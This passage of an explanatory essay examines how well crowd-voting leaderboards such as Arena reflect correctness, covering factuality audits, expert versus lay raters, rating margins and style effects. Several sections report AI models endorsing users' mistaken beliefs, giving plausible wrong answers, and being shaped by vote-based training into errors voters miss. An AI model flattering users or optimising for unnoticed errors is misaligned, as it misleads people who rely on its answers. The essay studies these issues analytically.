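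An answer can also fail even if every claim in it is true. If a parent asks for a child's dose of a medicine, a model could accurately describe the adult dose instead. The audit can also miss errors. In the earlier example of the discounted jacket, the price of 96 euros is wrong, but it can't be looked up, so the software might not extract it as a claim. The audit is better suited to checking names, dates and technical facts than reasoning about the user's own problem.

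Another difference comes from the rules for missing claims, under which a model that says it does not know the capital of Australia ties with one that correctly answers Canberra and beats one that answers Sydney. These rules are a sensible way to measure the harm of false statements, but they don't measure knowledge. A model could avoid losing on factuality by making no checkable claims, and Arena relies on voters to vote against it for being unhelpful.

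The rules also treat the same answer differently depending on its opponent. B's history of the canal has one doubtful claim out of six and is presumably true in aggregate, so it would tie with a refusal, but it loses to A's two accurate claims.

The checkers can also be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a preprint, asked five leading AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate 1,000 claims that real users had wanted checked as "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". On 67% of the claims, the systems did not all give the same answer, so at least one must have been wrong. But people tend to submit doubtful claims for checking, and choosing "mostly true" instead of "true" counted as disagreement, so Arena's checkers may do much better on the everyday claims in its battles. Using several checkers and calibrating their estimates should also help. The calibrated system's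 error rate on claims it has not seen before is important but still missing.

AI judges can also be too lenient with fluent text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had AI models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o then graded their written work and was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave higher scores than the official committee and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. It scored the best and worst papers only five points apart, while the committee scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a Polish model, 29 points apart. GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and grading a legal argument is much harder than looking up a single claim. Still, the study shows that an AI judge can miss weaknesses in an answer even when it has been given the correct one.

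A checker might also favour models from its own family. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Looking up claims one at a time is less open to this bias than choosing a favourite answer. But even a small bias could affect the differences between developers in the table above, and Arena does not say which models its checkers use when it reports those differences.

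Finally, Arena is auditing its own product. It chose the sample, the checkers, the temperature and the weight, and it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Finding a weak link between votes and truth goes against its interests, because its business is built on votes, but the audit also gives it a new product feature. Independent researchers would need the claims and the verdicts to check the audit. The factuality ranking is off by default, so most visitors will see the ratings without it.

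### When experts and lay people judge the same answers

Studies in medicine and counselling compare trained and untrained judges more directly. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. Three evaluators, classed as beginner, advanced and expert, preferred the doctor's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively. Their agreement was 0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

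They agreed much less about which answers contained false information, at 0.486. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. People can therefore agree almost completely on which answer is better while disagreeing about which answers contain errors. In this study, they still preferred the more accurate answers, as all three found far fewer errors in the doctors' answers. But the difference in quality was large, as with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, and two answers of similar quality would be a harder test.

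Lay people may also judge accuracy from their overall impression. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors and relatives of young patients rated chatbots' answers about fever in children. The doctors gave every chatbot significantly higher marks for accuracy than for other qualities, such as practicality and completeness. The relatives' marks did not differ significantly between qualities for any chatbot. The relatives may have rated every quality from one general opinion, but there may also have been too few ratings to detect a difference.

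In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The high-accuracy AI answers did significantly better on most measures, so accuracy apparently had some influence on the ratings. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of the kinds of errors participants missed.

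*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) asked experts and ordinary participants to rate chatbots' advice about abuse carried out through technology such as phones and online accounts. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts had called perfect and the rest, though the comparison included only 22 perfect answers and could have missed a moderate difference. Ten of the 22 came from GPT and only two from a chatbot called Aimee, yet Aimee was one of the two chatbots that inspired the most confidence.

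*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) studied emotional support, where correctness is harder to define. GPT-5.6 answered posts by people in distress, either with no special instructions, as a close friend or as a licensed therapist. The study looked particularly at endorsement, which includes agreeing with the writer's explanation of events or moral judgement of others. Endorsement can comfort someone who has been treated badly, but it can also strengthen a mistaken belief. The friend version endorsed more than the default, while the therapist version endorsed less and offered more alternative views.

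Ninety-four American adults and two clinically trained experts looked for these behaviours in the answers. On average, three lay people rated each answer. Their majority verdict found endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both experts had identified it. The share was higher for comfort (86%) and alternative views (67%). When both experts judged that endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

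The lay raters found all three versions about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based ratings have a blind spot. The evidence is suggestive, but the experts agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, on a scale similar to the one above). The versions also differed only modestly in how much they endorsed, so similar helpfulness ratings are not very surprising. And since endorsement is sometimes appropriate, a rater who likes it is not necessarily mistaken.

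Crowds have similar trouble recognising when a response lacks empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at responses that experts typically considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. This figure overstates how often a majority would have been wrong, because it counts conversations where only one crowdworker thought so. In another set of conversations, crowdworkers saw strong signs in 50% of cases that the responder had interpreted the other person's feelings, while experts saw them in 20%.

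The closest evidence for law is about how people use advice rather than how they rate it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI systems. A minority compared several models, and some asked other users before acting. Others acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. They treated form as evidence of quality even though their own legal problems were at stake. Arena's voters have even less reason to check, because a wrong vote does them no harm.

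One remedy is to let only qualified people vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where clinicians compare models on their own medical questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. They gave a reason for 153 of those votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. Clinicians would have to find another reason whenever both answers were right, so these shares don't show that they care less about accuracy.

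Among clinicians too, bold text and lists were significantly associated with winning in Wu and colleagues' regression. Length was not, although the preferred answers were typically longer (a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804). Adjusting for style changed the ratings little, and the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96. The clinicians also caught errors that few lay voters would notice. One rejected an answer because it described a balloon-shaped structure that did not appear in an image of brain tissue, and another spotted a reference that did not seem to exist.

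## How finely can the ratings separate the strongest models?

On 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated the first fifteen entries in Arena's text ranking, which covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, it should win the following shares of decisive votes:

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected share for Gemini 4 Carbon |
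|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

The ratings clearly separate strong models from weak ones. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, should lose almost four of every five decisive votes. At the top, the differences are slight. First and second place are seven points apart, which is no more than the gap between two entries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that differ only in a setting.

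In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, one standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place. At that rate, gaining seven points takes about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.33, as assumed in the earlier example, that means an answer only about 11% longer.

The text ranking almost certainly adjusts for length already, but the size of the adjustment depends on how the software measures style. Suppose one model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than another's. A length coefficient of 0.249 reduces the first model's lead by 43 points, and a coefficient of 0.20 reduces it by 35. That eight-point difference could swap first and second place. The estimates from different arenas vary by more than this, depending on the scale and on which other features the regression includes. The choice would matter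 little if the leading models all wrote similarly, because the adjustment would affect them equally. The effect of length may also have changed since 2024.

### Margins of error

For each model, Arena publishes a raw rank, which is its place by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. An undated copy of Arena's text ranking, with scores close to those of 22 November, includes these entries:

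| Raw rank | Developer | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 10 | Meta | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

If the errors in the first two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference between them is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so the leader could be from 7 points behind the second model to 15 points ahead. Its 19-point lead over the fourth model has a margin of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

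These margins are close to what coin tosses would give. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 22. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so two models would each need about 19,000 votes to distinguish a seven-point gap from chance. A one-point gap, like the one between sixth and seventh place, would require more than 900,000 votes each. More votes wouldn't remove an error that most voters share, such as a tendency to trust long answers.

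The treatment of ties also affects the spacing, because counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls ratings together. In Arena's version of the ranking that leaves out ties, the first four models score 1,550, 1,547, 1,533 and 1,526, and the Google model in ninth place drops to tenth, behind an Anthropic model.

### Removing two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting just two of 57,477 votes, about 0.003%, was enough to change the model in first place. The votes, which Arena had released, date from the time of GPT-4.

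Testing every deletion would take too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. The researchers instead gave each vote an influence score, which estimates how much the gap between two models would change without that vote. They deleted the votes whose removal should narrow the gap most and fitted the Bradley–Terry model again. The second fit confirms that the order changes, but the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change it.

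Upsets influence the ratings most. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its estimated strength in proportion to 0.05 (1 minus the prediction), while a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95. In both deleted votes, a preview version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B and once to StripedHyena Nous 7B. Without these losses, it overtook another GPT-4 preview. (Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about which preview was originally first.) One user had asked how to write an installable Python package, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated the losing answer clearly better both times.

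The study tests the worst case. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the votes, nearly 600, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they let models with overlapping confidence intervals share a place, they had to delete 29 votes to change who was first. The study therefore shows that the two previews were almost level, but not that a couple of careless votes would usually change the leader or that anyone manipulated the votes.

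Close contests produce this kind of fragility outside AI too. In a ranking of basketball teams from almost 110,000 NBA games, deleting 17 games changed which team came first. The most robust ranking came from MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. The researchers had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions explain this, but MT-Bench had only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart.

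Percentages of all votes can also mislead, because only a small part of Arena's nine million votes involves the leading models. The leader in the table of margins above was four points ahead and had 4,273 votes. Deleting roughly 50 of its wins would erase that lead. Those votes are about 0.0005% of all Arena votes, but more than 1% of the votes on that model.

### Contests between related models

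The Bradley–Terry model uses results against other opponents to predict how often one AI model should beat another. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that these predictions are too close to 50% when the two models are closely related. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

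In an old example from the theory of choice, people tend to agree on which of two recordings of the same piece of music is better, because the recordings differ in only a few details. Choosing between one of these recordings and something quite different depends more on taste. Two versions of a chatbot may be like the two recordings, so voters may tend to agree on which is better.

To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in strength by a factor k:

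log-odds that A wins = k × (a − b)

The researchers set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models, using 1.14 million decisive votes from 2023 and 2024. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. Votes from 2025 gave values of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wide uncertainty. When the researchers counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the values for the older votes fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, partly because related models tie more often.

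Votes tended to be more decisive when responses had similar wording and formatting, and less decisive when they differed greatly in length. Differences in form may make votes depend more on personal taste, but the data are observational, and related models also resemble each other in many unmeasured ways.

The top three models on 22 November all came from Google, so the finding applies to the very top of the ranking. It hardly changes the predicted result there, because k multiplies a small gap. Even a factor of 1.37 would widen a seven-point gap to only about ten points, and the higher-rated model would still be expected to win 51% of decisive votes.

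When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the older data for family relationships between models, ratings changed by up to 8 points, which is more than the current gap between first and second place. The overall order of the older ranking barely changed, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points.

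Direct votes between two models avoid the problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes gave a win rate that was typically within three percentage points of the true one, while votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many were collected. Even direct voting is slow for two models as close as the current leaders, because distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes nearly 10,000 decisive votes.

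### Stricter voters

A model can seem to get worse because its developer changed it or because people now expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two by studying models that stayed the same. They used 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions. The researchers then estimated

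chance of a "both are bad" vote = constant for the pair + b × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for the quality of the two models, so b measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. The estimate of b was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. Rejections became more common in all fourteen pairs with enough votes from both 2023 and 2024, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

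The rate rose by 1.90 points a month even when Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same network address, which usually means the same person or household. Harsher new voters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although people who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote.

Harder questions could have the same effect. The rise was 1.57 points after controls for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points on easy, single-turn English prompts. It also appeared between changes to Arena's website, and for models whose typical answer length stayed stable, which makes hidden changes to the models less likely. The data contained no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. They also couldn't tell whether people had raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws.

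Although voters became stricter, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The order of two models can therefore remain valid even as people become less satisfied with both.

Ratings from different years are hard to compare, partly because they are relative. If voters became less satisfied with all models, the ratings would not show it. Arena has kept its scale in place by fixing the rating of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, as Huang and colleagues describe, but what voters expect from a model with a given rating can still change.

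Stricter voting can also shrink the gaps between ratings if the software counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose 64% of the votes on a pair name a winner, and the stronger model wins two thirds of those. If each tie counts as half a win, its lead is about 75 points. If only 50% of votes name a winner and the stronger model wins the same share of them, its lead falls to about 58 points.

Voters also rarely compare old and new models directly. Arena notes in its changelog that it cannot collect more votes on a model after retiring it. A comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 model may therefore depend on a chain of models tested in the years between, with different voters and prompts at each step.

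We don't know whether voters have kept getting stricter since August 2024. In Caoui's figures, rejections of both answers fell to 11.4% in 2025, but either standards could have stopped rising or models could have improved faster than standards rose.

### When both answers are good

When a prompt is easy enough for both models to answer well, their difference in strength on it is close to zero, so even a small effect of style can decide the vote.

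Suppose A is 150 points stronger than B on hard prompts and equally strong on easy ones, and B's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If that extra length is worth 43 points, A would win 65% of decisive votes on hard prompts but only 44% on easy ones. Length would decide the winner only on the easy prompts.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from the spring and summer of 2025. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". The answers to these often differed very little, but users picked a winner in 79% of the battles, compared with 72.5% of battles overall. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary.

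They also selected mathematical questions with a definite answer and had two AI models check the responses. In the 2,143 battles where the checkers agreed, both responses were correct 67% of the time, and users still picked a winner in 56% of those battles. The correctness of the final answer could not have decided these roughly 800 votes. One response was correct and the other wrong in fewer than 500 battles, and users chose the correct one 74% of the time.

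When users picked a winner between two correct responses, the responses tended to explain the answer differently. An AI model labelled each response with traits such as "conciseness" and "structure richness". On average, the two responses shared 30% of the traits that either had, compared with 50% for randomly paired responses. No single style dominated among the winners, with 50% labelled concise and 48% elaborate. The labels could be wrong, and the comparison doesn't show that the differences in style caused the votes.

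The mix of prompts can also change the order of the models. No Claude model was in the overall top 20 in these data, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Jung and colleagues attribute this to precision with structured data, which most prompts on Arena don't require.

These results show that people often choose a winner when both answers are good, and that style is a plausible reason. They don't show that style has a stronger effect on easy prompts, because Jung and colleagues did not estimate separate style coefficients for easy and hard prompts. Extra length might add the same 43 points on both and still decide more of the easy battles, because the answers in those are otherwise so close.

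## Is the preference–correctness gap larger for frontier models?

A model's preference–correctness gap is the amount by which its standing with voters exceeds its standing on correctness. Ratings and shares of true claims have different units, so the calculation first standardises both. It subtracts the average of all models from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation:

gap = standardised preference − standardised correctness

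Suppose the models in a ranking have an average rating of 1,400, with a standard deviation of 50, and that on average 87% of their claims are true, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model rated 1,500 is 2 standard deviations above average in preference. If 88% of its claims are true, it is 0.5 standard deviations above average in correctness, so its gap is 1.5. A model that scores higher on correctness than on preference by this measure has a negative gap.

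Both standardised scores average zero, so the gaps between them do too. The gaps can therefore show which models do better with voters than on correctness, but not whether voters in general are becoming easier to mislead.

People who say that the gap is larger for frontier models could mean any of three things:

- The gap rises with capability, as independent benchmarks measure it.
- Length and formatting have larger coefficients in battles between two strong models.
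- Voters choose the less correct answer more often when both models are strong.

Only the claim about style coefficients has had something close to a direct test, and that analysis, of Compar:IA votes, gave it little support. Nobody appears to have published the comparison needed to test the claim about capability, or to have counted how often voters choose the less correct answer at different levels of model strength.

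One of these claims can be true without the others. If all the leading models write long, heavily formatted answers, style could matter a lot to voters without giving any of those models an advantage over the others. Voters could also miss more errors in strong models' answers because the questions are difficult, whatever the answers look like.

### Why the gap might widen

Better models may make errors that are harder to notice. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Users have less reason to look elsewhere after a plausible wrong answer than after a refusal.

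Good writing can widen the gap between preference and correctness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers. They filled in missing information themselves, accepted speculation as reasonable elaboration and had trouble spotting logical contradictions. They often skimmed or looked for keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

Even a voter who checks may miss the error. Some of the mistakes in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were "zombie statistics", wrong figures that reputable sources sometimes repeat, so a search could seem to confirm them.

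Training on votes could also leave a model with mostly errors that voters would miss. For example, a model might make 100 errors on a set of questions, 60 of which voters would notice. Because those 60 lose it votes, training might remove 50 of them but only 5 of the other 40. The model would then make 45 errors, 35 of which voters would miss. It would be much more accurate, but the share of its errors that voters miss would have risen from 40% to 78%.

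Arena gave a similar reason for not relying on votes alone when it introduced its factuality ranking. It said that people increasingly trust models on subjects they don't know themselves, and that models are becoming better than people at checking facts.

### Why it might not

Strong models make fewer errors, so voters have fewer chances to reward one. This invented example compares 1,000 battles between weak models with 1,000 between strong ones:

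| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Battles with exactly one correct answer | 400 | 100 |
| Share of those in which the voter picks the wrong answer | 25% | 40% |
| Wins for a wrong answer over a correct one | 100 | 40 |

Voters are worse at spotting strong models' errors, yet wrong answers beat correct ones in only 4% of all battles, down from 10%. Voters therefore choose the less correct answer more often as a share of battles with one correct answer, but less often as a share of all battles. The share of all battles matters more for the ranking, while the 40% share of battles with one correct answer matters more to someone who has received one of the wrong answers.

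The rise from 25% to 40% also wouldn't prove that the wrong answers had misled anyone. Poor votes can come from carelessness, malice or arbitrary choices between answers that are hard to tell apart, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). A voter who guesses picks the wrong answer half the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the correct answer guessed, the error rate would be 25% when half of the voters recognised it and 40% when only a fifth did. Only a rate above 50% would show by itself that something about the wrong answers was attracting votes.

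Votes follow content to some extent. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used software to list the key facts a good answer should contain, then scored the answers in about 7,000 Search Arena battles against those lists. The scores correlated significantly with votes. However, they measure how much an answer covers, and a long answer can cover every key fact and still add false ones.

Voters in 2024 also showed no sign of getting worse at telling models apart. In Chen and colleagues' data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not drift towards 50%. However, the models in those data are now old.

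### Top models fall on almost any second measure

Most leading models lose points as factuality gains weight, but this does not by itself show that the gap is wider at the frontier. As mentioned earlier, any two weakly related measures would produce such a fall, and it can be large.

Arena does not report the correlation between preference and factuality. If it were 0.3, the best prediction of a model's standardised factuality would be 0.3 times its standardised preference. A model 2 standard deviations above average in preference would have an expected factuality only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and an expected gap of 1.4. For a model 2 standard deviations below average in preference, the expected gap would be −1.4. Models reach the top partly through luck and partly through qualities such as a pleasant tone, neither of which improves their factuality scores.

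Sorting the same models by factuality would give the opposite impression. A model 2 standard deviations above average in factuality would have an expected preference of 0.6 and a gap of −1.4. Voters would then seem to underrate the most factual models the most.

The way out is to sort the models by a third measure that uses neither the votes nor the factuality checks, such as an index of benchmark results. With straight-line relationships, the expected gap is then

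expected gap = (correlation of preference with capability − correlation of correctness with capability) × standardised capability

If capability had a correlation of 0.7 with votes and 0.4 with correctness, a model 2 standard deviations above average in capability would have an expected gap of 0.6. If the two correlations were equal, the expected gap wouldn't rise with capability. The claim that more capable models have a larger gap therefore depends on whether capability correlates more strongly with votes than with correctness.

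Zilinskas and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.717 between Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough figure for the first correlation. The correlation between such an index and factuality is still missing, and would ideally be measured on the same models and kinds of prompts.

Random error in the factuality scores could also create a false gap. If half of the variation in those scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.7 with capability would appear as 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.49. The gap would then seem to rise by 0.21 for every standard deviation of capability, even if the true gap stayed constant. Arena's audit is large, so this error should matter mainly for models with few audited battles.

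Capability and correctness also need separate measures. If the same measure were used for both, their correlation would be 1, and the formula could only show a gap that stays level or shrinks.

### Correlations shrink among similar models

Votes and correctness can agree well across all models but poorly among the leaders without any change in how people vote, though a critic of crowd rankings might cite this pattern as evidence against them.

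Take a correlation of 0.8 across all models, with both scores standardised. A model's correctness is then 0.8 times its preference plus a remainder with a standard deviation of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Now keep only a group of similar models, whose preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1. The part of correctness that follows preference now has a standard deviation of only 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The remainder still has one of 0.6, so the correlation within the group is

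0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.2 / 0.632 ≈ 0.32

Correctness still relates to preference score in the same way for every model, but the models' preference scores are so close that other factors account for most of the differences in their correctness.

Only 34 points separate the first and fifteenth models on Arena, so a low correlation between preference and correctness among those fifteen would not be surprising.

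The same effect may explain some of the differences between benchmarks in Zilinskas and colleagues' comparison. The unadjusted Compar:IA ranking had correlations above 0.7 with the two benchmarks that covered more than 30 of its models. Its correlations with the five that covered 10 to 17 ranged from 0.382 to 0.699. Developers may be more likely to run some of the harder tests on their stronger models, which would narrow the range of ability among the models tested. Correlations from samples this small also vary a lot by chance, and the benchmarks test different skills.

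### Does the gap rise with capability?

Arena found that most open models lose points when factuality gains weight in its ranking, although they mostly rank below the leading proprietary models. OpenAI's models, which include some of the most capable, rise or stay level. If the gap grew steadily with capability, weaker models should tend to gain points. The pattern seems to depend more on the developer than on the model's strength.

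Ratings are relative, so Claude, Gemini and most open models fall only in relation to GPT and Grok models. Choosing a different fixed point for the scale would change how many models fall, but not how far they move relative to each other.

Arena's comparison of successive flagship models is better evidence because it orders them by release date instead of by votes. Google's and Anthropic's models have become more popular while their factuality has stayed about level over the past year. Arena says that Gemini "seems to be getting less factual over time". For these two developers, the gap has probably widened as their models improved. For OpenAI, preference and factuality have risen together, so making models more capable or more popular doesn't necessarily widen the gap.

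Release date is only a proxy for capability, and the prompts have changed too. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories* reported that people asked harder questions as models improved, so newer models may have faced questions where false claims are easier to make. Arena compares two answers to the same prompt, which removes much of this problem, but a newer model may still attempt more detailed answers to hard questions.

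Compar:IA provides an example in the other direction. In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth in the unadjusted ranking on its live site, ten places above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Voters favored the much less capable model, since Zilinskas and colleagues list Epoch index scores of 140.33 for 2.5 Flash and 154.90 for 3.1 Pro. Style control lowered 2.5 Flash to 12th place and 3.1 Pro to 27th. This is only one pair, and the index measures capability more broadly than whether the answers on Compar:IA were correct, but such a reversal would be less likely if the gap rose steadily with capability.

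### Does style matter more between strong models?

Only Zilinskas and colleagues seem to have estimated style coefficients separately by model strength, in the three rating groups described earlier. In rating points, their estimates for one standard deviation more of each feature are:

| Feature | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Lists | 22 | 15 | −10 |
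| Headers | 17 | 2 | 22 |
| Battles | 32,439 | 13,691 | 15,928 |

An answer with one standard deviation more of all three features would gain about 72 points in the lowest-rated group of models, 36 in the middle group and 35 in the highest. The combined effect of formatting was therefore about half as large among the highest-rated models as among the lowest-rated, although the effect of headers alone was slightly larger among the highest-rated.

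This is evidence against the claim that style matters more between strong models, but it is not conclusive. The researchers did not publish uncertainty intervals for the three groups, and the split leaves out length. Formatting also helped determine which models reached the highest group. Sorting the models by an independent benchmark would avoid that problem.

A larger length coefficient in comparisons between strong models would also be hard to interpret. If one standard deviation of extra length always adds 0.25 to the log-odds of winning, the regression gives a length coefficient of 0.25, and an answer that much longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56% of the time.

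In other battles, one answer may have much better content, worth 2 units of log-odds. Suppose the better answer is the longer one half of the time. The longer answer then wins 90% of the battles where it has better content and 15% of the rest, or about 53% overall. Because the regression doesn't account for differences in content, it gives a length coefficient of only about 0.11.

If strong models' answers differ less in content than weak models' answers do, length would have a larger coefficient in comparisons between strong models even if voters valued length equally in both cases. Length would then decide more of the votes, but the larger coefficient wouldn't show that people find strong models' errors harder to see.

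Comparisons over time don't show stronger style effects either. Arena's length coefficient hardly changed between August 2024 and April 2025, and no later figure on the same scale is available for frontier models. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.29 for lists, 0.22 for bold and 0.17 for length. The formatting coefficients are much larger than Arena's, but they come from few votes on weak models.

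### Arena Expert

If voters are easier to mislead on difficult subjects, their votes on expert questions deserve attention. In November 2025, the company then called LMArena launched Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on such questions. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek-V3 classifies each prompt by whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. It labels about 5.5% of prompts as expert, while an older category, Arena Hard, covers about a third.

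Arena Expert therefore selects prompts, not voters, and the labelling model has no information about users beyond what they typed. LMArena's December 2025 follow-up, *Studying the Frontier*, nonetheless describes the category as the hardest prompts "from expert users" and contrasts experts with general users. Because the person who writes a prompt also casts the vote, the category probably has a higher proportion of experts than Arena as a whole. But one of the company's own examples of an expert prompt is a request for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, and a user who needs that explanation may struggle to notice a mistake in the proof.

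Scale AI has better information about its voters. Scale Labs takes a user's latest job title from their résumé and has a language model assign it to one of 12 professions, a method it applied to 108,176 battle prompts from Showdown. This could allow comparisons between lawyers' votes on legal questions and other people's, which Arena Expert can't make.

Votes on expert prompts separate the leading models more clearly. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models covered an average range of 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. If people had been guessing on expert prompts, the range should have narrowed. But a wide range doesn't show that they chose correctly, because the models would also be separated if voters consistently favoured confident answers.

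The December analysis covered 139 models with ratings above 1,300 and used style control. It subtracted each model's general rating from its rating on expert prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 85 points higher on expert prompts, while Grok 4.1 rated 25 points lower. As a result, Grok's 5-point lead over Claude on general prompts became a 105-point lead for Claude on expert prompts, and Claude's expected share of decisive votes against Grok rose from 49% to 65%.

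"Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on expert prompts than their predecessors. GPT-4o lost between 29 and 39 points, and Google's small open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70. General votes may therefore underrate many of the most capable models relative to weaker ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap widened at the frontier.

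Part of this comes from the wider range of ratings on expert prompts. If every distance from the average grows by half, as the change from 56 to 84 points suggests, a model 60 points above average gains 30 points and one 60 points below loses 30. But the wider range can't explain why Grok 4.1, which started from a high position, lost points. Mathematics and engineering are also more common among expert prompts, and Claude models are particularly strong in mathematics.

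Some models that did well on expert prompts in 2025 also did well in Arena's factuality audit in 2026:

| Model | Expert rating minus general rating | Factuality in the later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 (+52 for the thinking version) | Anthropic's most factual Opus model until 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | +14 to +40 | Google's most factual series |
| Grok 4 | +22 | Solid |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 | Much worse than Grok 4 |

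These cases suggest that votes on expert prompts may follow factuality more closely than general votes do. That would be encouraging, because the argument for a widening gap predicts that voters do worst on difficult material. But these are only the models that Arena's posts happen to single out, and others may not fit. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking models gained 64 points on expert prompts, while most open models lost points in the audit. A correlation across all the models in both analyses would be much more informative.

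LMArena also compared the expert ranking with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and found the two largely consistent. Five models appear in both, but LMArena did not know whether OpenAI had tested the thinking or the ordinary version of one of them, Claude Opus 4.1. The rankings put nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order if it was the thinking version, and seven if it was the ordinary one.

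### Do voters choose the less correct answer more often?

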